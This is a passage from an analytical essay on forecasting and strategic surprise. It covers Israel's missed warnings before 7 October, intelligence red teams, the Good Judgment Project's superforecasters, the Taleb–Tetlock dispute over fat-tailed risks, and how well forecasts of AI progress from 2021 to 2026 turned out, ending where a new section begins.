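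Hamas had imagined it, however, and the Israeli army had a copy of the plan. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, named after the army's codename for the plan, reports that Israeli intelligence found an early version in 2018 and a detailed one of about 40 pages in May 2022. The detailed version called for a barrage of rockets, drones to disable the cameras and automatic guns on the border, and fighters breaking through the barrier at 60 points, but it gave no date. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Israel knew Hamas’ attack plan more than a year ago*, found that experts had judged an attack on that scale to be beyond Hamas's ability.

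In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, reported that Hamas had spent a day practising something very like the plan, including the capture of a kibbutz. A colonel praised her work but called the scenario "totally imaginative". She answered that the 1973 attack had seemed imaginary too. But she did not say that war was imminent or dispute the general view that Hamas's leader did not want one.

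Israeli officers relied on two beliefs, that Hamas could not carry out the plan and that it did not want a large war. Someone who is 90% sure of each should give an invasion a 1% chance only if the two are independent. These were not, because an organization that spends a day rehearsing an invasion is getting better at it and is probably also more interested in it than its enemies think.

As in Clarke's memo, Israeli officials had imagined an attack but got the size wrong. The army's most extreme planning scenario had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. On the night before the attack, Israel's internal security service, the Shin Bet, noticed Hamas members activating Israeli SIM cards. Michigan Public (2025) reports that agents dismissed this because a similar number had come into use at the same time a year earlier. At 4:30 a.m. the head of the service briefed his deputies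 on the worrying signs, and a team went south to prepare for a possible infiltration, a response that might have been enough for the attack they had in mind.

An expert committee led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's investigations and reported in November 2025. According to Israel National News, the committee identified six causes of the surprise, including a mistaken conception of Hamas, the failure to deal with the Jericho Wall plan, and poor decisions during the night before the attack, and concluded that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence.

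The SIM cards fit Wohlstetter's account well, but the plan does not, because analysts had found it, translated it and argued about it. Dahl's account fits the plan better, because the warning was very precise about the method but not the date, and senior officers were not receptive. In *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, Jones and Pinfold (2025) quote a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service who blamed a failure of imagination, as others had after the 2001 attacks. Jones and Pinfold put more weight on assumptions about Hamas that came from the prime minister's office and that the agencies deferred to. If they are right, another scenario would have made little difference, since officers already had one and did not believe it.

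The official account is still incomplete. Roni Numa, the retired general investigating how the army handled the plan, said in July 2026 that the plan had been "at our doorstep" for nearly a decade, Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened* reports. On 25 November 2026 Israel's parliament voted 65 to 50 for a bill to create an independent state commission, which could also examine the politicians. The bill must still pass three more readings, according to Karmel's *Knesset advances bills to form Oct. 7 state commission of inquiry*.

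Fabian, in *IDF chief says military learning from disaster*, reports that the army now intends to prepare for what its enemies are able to do, whatever it believes about their intentions, and to update its planning scenarios every six months. This approach would have helped in 2023 only if officers had also judged Hamas's abilities correctly. It is also expensive, because a country's neighbours are able to do many things they will never do, so the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, wants a larger army.

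### Red teams and fiction writers

Governments have also tried to organize imagination and dissent by setting up *red teams*, groups whose job is to think like the enemy or argue against the prevailing view. The CIA set up one, called the Red Cell, within days of the September 2001 attacks. Israeli military intelligence has had a unit for arguing the opposite case since the 1973 war. In the weeks before October 2023, the Israeli army also formed red teams to re-examine its assumptions about Hamas. They reported at the end of September and, according to Ynet, largely agreed with the prevailing view that Hamas was not seeking escalation.

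One case proves little, but experimental evidence also gives some reason to doubt the value of appointing someone to dissent. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. Real disagreement may still not change a decision, since the analyst in Unit 8200 really disagreed and her superiors could overrule her.

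Red teams that attack real defences are much easier to evaluate than those that question assumptions, because their successes can be counted. In 2015 undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got banned weapons or mock explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. RAND researchers reported in 2016 that US intelligence agencies did not systematically check whether their structured methods, which include red teams and devil's advocacy, improved their analysis.

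Fiction writers have also been asked to imagine threats. In October 2001 a research institute funded by the US Army gathered Hollywood screenwriters and directors to think up possible terrorist attacks. From 2020 to 2023 the French defence ministry paid a panel of science fiction writers and illustrators, the Red Team Défense, to invent threats for the years 2030 to 2060. Military and scientific experts advised the panel. In one of its first stories, a nation of pirates attacks a space elevator at the French launch site in South America. The ministry published some of the stories and kept others secret.

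Novelists can write about events that an intelligence service thinks unlikely, but their stories have to be believable. The producers of *Fauda*, an Israeli television thriller about undercover agents, once turned down a script in which Hamas fighters stormed the Gaza fence. According to Jones and Pinfold, they found it implausible.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether the French panel improved anyone's foresight, and the threats it imagined are too far off to be checked soon. The ministry could find out sooner whether the stories had any practical use by recording, for each one, whether anybody began watching for a new warning sign or changed a defence because of it. It could then compare the total with what its ordinary planners achieved in the same time.

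## Forecasting tournaments and the dispute over rare, very large events

US intelligence agencies rarely checked whether red teams improved their analysis, but they paid for a large test of probability forecasts. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the agencies, ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events. The winning team found people who forecast much better than others year after year. Nassim Taleb thinks this skill is of little use against the events that do the most damage, and he spent a decade arguing about it with Philip Tetlock, one of the team's leaders.

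### From experts to superforecasters

Tetlock's earlier study, which divided experts into foxes and hedgehogs, collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. People often cite the study as proof that experts do no better than random guessing, but Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the experts had little reason to do their best, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there were no public winners or losers.

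In IARPA's tournament, five university-based teams answered the same questions, and IARPA graded their forecasts with Brier scores. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that after the second year IARPA stopped funding every university team except the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

The project also ran experiments on its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which had 199 questions. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers as often as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams, and gave some about 45 minutes of training in using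 base rates, averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence.

After the first year the researchers took the 60 most accurate people, about 2% of the total, and put them in five teams of 12. They called them superforecasters. These are the average scores in the second year, on Brier's original doubled scale, where answering 50% to a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5:

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
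|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone did little better than someone who always answered 50%. Superforecasters did about as well in the first week as the untrained people did in the last week, when much more news was available.

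In the first year, some forecasters instead received scenario training, which taught them to imagine more possible futures and to avoid predicting too much change. It made them more accurate than people with no training, but training in probability worked better. This is one of the few direct comparisons between the two approaches, though it shows only which one helps people more when they answer questions that somebody else has written.

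Tetlock and colleagues attribute gains of roughly 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, to training, and to teamwork or prediction markets. Better ways of pooling the forecasts added another 35%. The project gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the pooled probability further from 50%, a step called *extremizing*. A common formula turns a pooled probability $p$ into

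$$\frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}.$$

With $a = 2$, for example, 70% becomes 84%. This makes sense if several people have each reached 70% from different evidence, because their combined evidence would justify more confidence, but not if they have all read the same newspaper. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites an expert who thought extremizing had succeeded in the tournament by a fluke, since it would be expected to bring small gains most of the time and occasional big losses.

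*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) models a tournament of 100 questions whose true probabilities range from 5% to 95%. About one time in nine, a player who is off by 10 percentage points on every question will get a better score than a player who knows all the true probabilities. Among hundreds of forecasters, some of the top 2%, the superforecasters, must therefore owe their place partly to luck, and we should expect them to do worse the following year.

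*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, and AI Impacts notes that about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next. This is good evidence of skill, but not quite as strong as it looks, because the researchers had also given them excellent teammates and a flattering title, and both may have raised their scores. Tetlock and colleagues say they don't know how well regular forecasters would have done with the same title.

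### What the questions left out

IARPA wanted to know quickly who forecast well, so its questions had to have clear answers within months. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the question writers also chose events that they thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening, such as the possible fall of Syria's government in 2013. This was sensible because anyone can score almost perfectly on a question about nuclear war tomorrow by giving it a tiny probability, so such a question doesn't help to identify good forecasters.

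But it meant the tournament hardly tested forecasts of unlikely events, or of anything several years away. Most questions also had yes-or-no answers, which don't record how large an event is. If a question asks whether a naval clash will kill at least ten people, a clash that kills 11 and a war that kills 11 million both count as a yes. The questions also could not cover a danger that no question writer had thought of.

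### How far ahead can people see?

According to AI Impacts' summary of Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Tetlock (2015) described a bigger gap in *Edge Master Class 2015*, saying that superforecasters were about as accurate at 400 days as others were at about 80. The two comparisons use different measures, but in both the advantage is a matter of months, and few of the tournament's questions looked further ahead than that.

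The evidence on longer-range forecasts is mostly discouraging. In Tetlock's early study, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. He told the same Edge audience that those who did beat chance at that range did no better than simple extrapolation.

Longer forecasts have a better chance of being right about things that change slowly. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 or 25 years. One measure was the area under the curve (AUC). For nuclear weapons, this is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which a country acquired them than to one in which it did not. Guessing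 scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, reports that specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on forecasts about nuclear weapons 25 years ahead. Borders were harder to forecast, with scores of 0.86 even at five years, and specialists had no advantage. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, suggests that specialists did better on nuclear weapons because the subject is technical and a well-informed amateur will miss important things.

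A score of 0.97 over 25 years is remarkable, but the follow-up suggests that most of the questions were easy, and that the experts were unusually good. Few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, and a forecaster gets credit for ranking any of them above a country with no interest in doing so. The AUC also depends only on the order of the probabilities. If an expert had divided all her probabilities by ten, her score would have been the same, so it can't show whether she could tell a 1% danger from a 0.1% one.

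### The black swan argument

In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb defined a black swan as an event that lies outside what people expect from past experience, has an extreme effect, and seems explainable once it has happened. The definition covers both unimagined events and some underrated ones. His argument about forecasting has four steps:

1. Some quantities, such as deaths in wars and pandemics, have fat tails, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total.
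2. Enormous events are rare, so past data usually contain too few of them to show how large the next one could be or how likely it is.
3. So nobody can reliably predict particular ones, or estimate the average damage from past averages.
4. People should therefore limit how much such an event could hurt them, whether or not they expect it.

Human height has thin tails, so adding the tallest person alive to a random thousand people would barely change their average height, but wealth has fat tails, and adding the richest person would completely change their average wealth. With fat tails, the average settles extremely slowly as observations are added. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020; published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2022) gives the example of a distribution in which 20% of cases account for 80% of the total. It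 would take about 100 trillion observations to estimate its average as reliably as 30 observations can estimate the average of a bell curve.

The argument allows that something can be known about such events. A statistician may know quite well how often pandemics of different sizes occur and still be unable to predict the next one. Taleb and colleagues call the reading that nothing can be known the central misunderstanding of the book.

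Tetlock prefers to think of swans in shades of grey, with some events harder to foresee than others. The US National Intelligence Council's list of possible black swans for 2030 included pandemics, solar storms and the collapse of the European Union, all of which people had discussed for years. His dispute with Taleb is mostly about familiar dangers like these, rather than events nobody has imagined.

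### Yes-or-no events and open-ended losses

Taleb and Tetlock first wrote about the problem together, in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). They distinguish "binaries", which have a yes-or-no result, from "vanilla" exposures, where the gain or loss depends on how large the event is. They argue that most real exposures are vanilla and that binary forecasts capture them poorly.

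Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, gives the example of a trader who tells his boss that the market will probably rise, but bets that it will fall. His forecast and his bet are consistent. If the market has a 70% chance of rising 1% and a 30% chance of falling 10%, it is likely to rise, but its average change is a fall of 2.3%.

Fat tails make the gap much wider. Suppose that losses are at least 1, in millions of dollars, and follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss greater than $x$ is

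$$P(X > x) = x^{-\alpha}.$$

The tail exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly large losses become rare, and a smaller exponent means a fatter tail. An insurer agrees to pay the part of any loss above a threshold $K$. If $\alpha$ is greater than 1, its expected payment is the chance of a loss above $K$ multiplied by the average amount by which such losses exceed it:

$$K^{-\alpha} \times \frac{K}{\alpha - 1}.$$

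For a threshold of 100, two plausible exponents give very different results:

| Tail exponent | Chance of a loss above 100 | Average excess when that happens | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0063 | 1,000 | 6.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 |

Two analysts who disagree about the exponent give probabilities of a large loss that differ by a factor of six, and their estimates of the damage differ by a factor of more than thirty. A tournament would hardly distinguish them, because large losses almost never occur, and when none does, each analyst's penalty under the logarithmic scoring rule is less than 0.01 bits.

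Even if both put the chance of a large loss at 0.001, they would still expect excesses of 1,000 and 200, so their estimates of the damage would differ by a factor of five. With thin tails this matters much less, since losses above a high threshold are usually only slightly above it. Taleb concludes that with fat tails there is no typical "collapse" or "disaster", so knowing the probability of one isn't enough to decide how much insurance to buy.

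If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the expected payment is infinite, so no premium would be enough unless the contract limits what the insurer pays.

### Covid-19 and the tail of pandemics

The Covid-19 pandemic turned the argument into a public quarrel. In June 2020, the *International Journal of Forecasting* invited Taleb and the epidemiologist John Ioannidis to set out their opposing views (International Institute of Forecasters, *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis*, 2020). In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) blamed the failure on bad data, wrong assumptions and groupthink, among other causes.

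Later evaluations support their title. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two thirds of the models did no better than assuming case numbers would stay the same. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated 9.7 million forecasts made one to four weeks ahead. While cases were rising in three of the waves, ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time did so less than half the time. Forecasters did worst when cases were changing fast, which is when hospitals most needed accurate forecasts.

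Taleb and colleagues thought that both the forecasters and their critics had missed the point, because a single-number forecast gives little information about a fat-tailed quantity even when it turns out to be right. Ioannidis had warned in March 2020 against making decisions without reliable data. Taleb's group replied that uncertainty is a reason to act early when a danger multiplies. If infections double every three days, waiting two weeks for better data makes the outbreak about 25 times larger. They also objected to Ioannidis's comparison of the risk to people under 65 with that of driving to work, since a car crash doesn't cause more crashes in the following weeks.

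In passing, they called superforecasting a "masquerade". They thought that anyone assessing extreme risks should use *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics that fits a curve only to the largest observations. Its central result is that for a very wide range of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold $u$ follow nearly the same formula:

$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

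Here $\beta$ sets the scale and $\xi$ determines how fat the tail is. When $\xi$ is positive, it equals $1/\alpha$. Dutch engineers use the theory to decide how high to build dykes, which have to withstand floods worse than any on record.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied it to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than a thousand people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average 4.9 million. Using the roughly 25 epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, they estimated $\xi$ at 1.62, which puts $\alpha$ at about 0.6 and implies an infinite average. A death toll can't exceed the world's population, so they set that as an upper limit and got an average of about 7 million.

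This improves on averaging past death tolls, but it depends on a small sample. By Cirillo and Taleb's formula, an epidemic that has killed 200,000 people has about a 5% chance of going on to kill 100 million. With $\beta$ unchanged, lowering $\xi$ by one standard error (0.52) reduces that chance to under 2%, and raising it by one standard error increases the chance to about 9%. Cirillo and Taleb randomly changed each death toll by up to 20%, ten thousand times over, and $\xi$ consistently stayed above 1. That test accounts for errors in the old records, but not for the luck of which enormous epidemics happened to occur.

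Extreme value theory also assumes that the threshold is high enough for the formula to work, and that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the largest event on record. For pandemics, it assumes that one unchanging process has produced them from ancient Athens to the age of vaccines and air travel. Taleb and colleagues themselves warn that global transport makes past intervals between pandemics a poor guide to the present risk. Their method is therefore also a form of extrapolation, and it can fail when a trend breaks.

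### Do the two approaches complement each other?

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock and colleagues answer that superforecasting was never meant to measure the tails of distributions. They see the two research programmes as complementary. Forecasters try to catch more real dangers for a given number of false alarms, while Taleb wants governments to accept many more false alarms when the danger is systemic. They illustrate this with hypothetical figures, loosely based on the tournament results:

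| Share of real events caught | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Superforecasters do better than other forecasters at every level of caution, but at the most cautious level both groups raise the alarm almost all the time. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common the event is. Suppose both groups catch half of the events that happen. If 30% of the events they are asked about happen, 57% of the superforecasters' alarms are real, against 41% for the others. If only one in 1,000 happens, superforecasters raise about 320 false alarms for each real one and the others about 620, provided the same error rates hold for rare events. Nobody has shown that they do, and Tetlock and colleagues accept that the benefits of their methods probably shrink towards zero as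 events get rarer.

They also argue that Taleb relies on probabilities without admitting it. Anyone can tell a story in which a new crop or a particle accelerator destroys the world, and a government that acted on every such story would have to ban nearly everything. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, and they apply their precautions only to dangers that multiply and have fat tails. That leaves fewer stories, but governments would still have to judge which of them are too improbable to act on. Nawalkha argues in *Fooled by the Black Swan* that too much caution can also hurt investors, since people who avoid shares and corporate bonds for fear of a crash can end up much poorer.

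Taleb, Richman and colleagues reply in *The Probability Conflation* (2023) that the approaches are not complementary, and say that the 2013 paper with Tetlock had claimed the opposite of complementarity. Their main argument is that skill at estimating the chance of passing a threshold provides no information about the damage beyond it. A change in the distribution can even make large losses rarer while increasing the expected damage.

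They add that a small error in a probability can correspond to a huge error in the size of the event. Suppose an engineer wants a wall that only one flood in 1,000 will overtop, but her probabilities are too low by a factor of ten. She should have planned for the flood she calls one-in-10,000. If flood heights follow a bell curve, she should have built for 3.7 standard deviations above the average instead of 3.1. If they follow the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, she should have built for 4,300 times the minimum flood height instead of 530 times.

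Taleb and his co-authors are right that a probability alone is not enough. But "no information" goes too far, because the expected payment in the insurance example is the chance of a large loss multiplied by the average excess. If a forecaster correctly halves that chance and the average excess stays the same, the expected payment halves too. In principle, then, forecasters could estimate the chance that an outbreak becomes a pandemic, and extreme value theory could be used to estimate how bad pandemics get. This works only if the average damage is finite, or if there is a sensible upper limit like the one Cirillo and Taleb used.

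They also ask whether refining the probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would matter. Usually it wouldn't. If a precaution would certainly prevent the damage, the change affects the decision only when the precaution costs between 15% and 17% of that damage. Tetlock and colleagues give a better example when they ask what a US president would have done differently in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. That change would have justified spending ten times as much on precautions.

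Both sides also made weaker points. Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to publish the returns of his investment strategy. He replied that a single track record can't support a general claim, and then asked why people who forecast so well weren't rich.

### Telling 1% from 0.1%

One could test whether superforecasters can estimate small probabilities, but it would take a great many questions. Suppose one forecaster says that each of a set of dangers has a 1% chance of happening within a year, another says 0.1%, and one of them is right. A set of 100 questions would be too few to show which, because quite possibly none of the dangers would happen even if 1% is correct.

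A reasonable test would be to side with the first forecaster if at least three of the events happen and with the second otherwise. The organizers would need about 630 questions to keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 5%, whichever forecaster is right. Telling 0.1% from 0.01% would take about 6,300. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters answered a little over 400 questions in four years, and the question writers had tried to leave out anything with a chance below 10%.

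Adding more forecasters would not solve the problem, because if a thousand people forecast the same pandemic, there is still only one outcome to check their forecasts against. Organizers can ask about many dangers in many countries, as some later tournaments have begun to do, including for AI. But the dangers have to be fairly independent. If one war could cause a famine, a financial crash and a cyberattack, questions about all four provide less evidence than questions about four unrelated events would. Such a test would also measure only average accuracy, so someone could underestimate the risk of pandemics, overestimate the risk of solar storms and still pass.

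Tetlock suggests checking in the meantime whether people's small probabilities are consistent. Someone who gives the same chance of being paralysed in a car accident next week as in the whole of next year must be wrong about at least one of them, and we can tell this without waiting to see whether an accident happens. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, though, since a forecaster whose probabilities are all ten times too high could easily pass.

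## Forecasts of AI progress, 2021 to 2026

Few subjects have attracted as many forecasts with specific dates in recent years as artificial intelligence. Since 2021, AI researchers, superforecasters, people who extend trends and scenario writers have all made numerical forecasts of how fast AI would improve, and many of the outcomes were known within a year or two.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of how AI would do on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the forecasters didn't expect a score above 50% until 2025. By the end of June 2022 the best score was 50.3%.

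Forecasters did better in a second round of forecasts, for June 2023. The best score on MATH was 69.6%. The Metaculus crowd was well calibrated, but forecasts from the platform that had supplied the first round's forecasters were again too low. This round was easier because forecasters already knew about the jump to 50.3%.

### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022, between those two results, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI went on to achieve:

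| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Under the logarithmic rule, the superforecasters' penalties add up to 15 bits and the specialists' to 9. If the four results were independent, this 6-bit gap would mean that the specialists had given the combined outcome 64 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the same general improvement in language models contributed to all four results, so the evidence in the specialists' favor is much weaker than that.

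The specialists may also have been more accurate partly because they expected more of technology in general. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the specialists by more. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

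Neither group's members beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which assuming no change usually works, but that method would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. Accuracy was also unrelated to people's beliefs about catastrophes by 2100, so these scores don't show whose long-range estimates to trust.

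### Forecasts for a single year

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the year's AI progress in a survey run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI. Most had some experience in the field, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
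|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
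| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2021 and 2022. But about two thirds of the forecasters answered the survey after OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the starting figure was out of date, and partly because many forecasters expected revenue only to double or triple. It grew almost fivefold from the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion.

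The forecasters may also have done well on benchmarks partly because of who took part. Readers of an AI newsletter who expect rapid progress will forecast well in a year of rapid progress. But in this group, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

A broader group did worse on a similar question. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys more than 330 specialists and 60 superforecasters. In late 2025, the median specialist expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark had only 15 problems, so the model solved five. Earlier models had solved three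 between them. The forecast was too low, but so few problems provide only weak evidence of its quality.

### Why training loss did not predict particular abilities

AI companies did have one very regular trend to extend. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. Its *training loss* is its average penalty under the logarithmic rule, the same rule that forecasters use for rain or wars. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that this loss falls smoothly as companies use more computation, $C$, in training. A common form of the law is

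$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the part that no amount of training can remove, because nobody could predict every word. If $b$ is 0.05, ten times as much computation removes about 11% of the rest. OpenAI used such a curve to predict the final loss of GPT-4, its 2023 model, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

But loss is an average over every kind of text, and a model can gain an important ability while its average hardly moves. Suppose that a mathematics problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right with probability $p$. It solves the problem with probability

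$$p^{20},$$

which is about 1% if $p$ is 80%, 36% if $p$ is 95%, and 82% if $p$ is 99%. Suppose also that such steps make up one in every thousand pieces of text. Going from 80% to 99% would then lower the average loss by about 0.0003 bits, out of a total of two or three bits. A forecaster watching only the loss would not notice.

She could do better by tracking $p$ itself, which improves more gradually than the share of problems solved. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparently sudden abilities come from all-or-nothing marking of this kind. OpenAI likewise predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from much smaller models. But this method works only for abilities that somebody has thought to measure, and trends in those can also change. On one task, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Larger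 models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Researchers also found ways to get better results from models with a given loss. The Google model that scored 50.3% on MATH had extra training on mathematical texts, wrote out its reasoning, and gave the answer that came up most often across many attempts. With a single attempt, it scored 33.6%. Nobody could have used a curve of training loss to predict the gain from choosing the most common answer.

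### The length of tasks

The research group METR measures ability more directly. It records how long human experts take to do various software tasks, and estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. In March 2025 it reported that this *time horizon* had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the horizon is $h_0$ now and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months the trend gives

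$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/d}.$$

In April 2026 the expert panel forecast the 80% horizon at the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for specialists, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for members of the public. Doubling every seven months would give 3.4 hours, but progress had been faster since 2024. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. At 4.5 months, the trend would give about 5.5 hours. On 8 May, while the panel was still answering, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's median for the end of the year and close to the other two.

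The specialists' longer-range answer is harder to explain. They gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, but even at seven months per doubling, the trend would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Either they expected a sharp slowdown soon after 2026, or they didn't compare their two answers. Superforecasters said 2028, much closer to the trend.

METR's trend has been one of the better guides to AI progress, but using it to predict when a larger change will happen requires further assumptions. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast when an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought a horizon of one year of work would be enough, where he had previously required three. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward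 by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that the right horizon is unclear and that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the doubling time will shorten. The three now prefer to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up engineers, which is closer to what they want to predict.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland had also worked on the best-known scenario of AI progress, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In this detailed story, AI takes over coding at AI companies in 2027, speeds up AI research and leads to superintelligence by the end of that year. In one ending the companies race on, and in the other they slow down. Unlike Shell's planners, Kokotajlo and his colleagues aimed for accuracy, and they included many figures that readers could check. They later stressed that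 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with actual events. They estimated that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and found most of the descriptive predictions on schedule. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the pace estimate to about 75%. The estimate depends on how the predictions are averaged. In the first grading, weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, had already produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

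At 65% of the story's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo warn against extrapolating this simply, because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, while help from AI could speed progress up.

This is a good result for a scenario, even considering that two of its writers did the grading. By the same measure, scores on MATH had risen more than four times as fast as Steinhardt's forecasters expected. But the quantities graded so far mostly continue existing trends. The scenario's dramatic events begin in 2027, so its accuracy about 2025 is only weak evidence that AI research will suddenly accelerate.

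Some of the people involved also did well on ordinary forecasting questions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo ranked 41st and his co-author Thomas Larsen 16th out of 413 in the AI Digest survey. However, these ranks are from staff who agreed to be named, and Lifland had chosen the scoring method.

### Forecasts that keep moving

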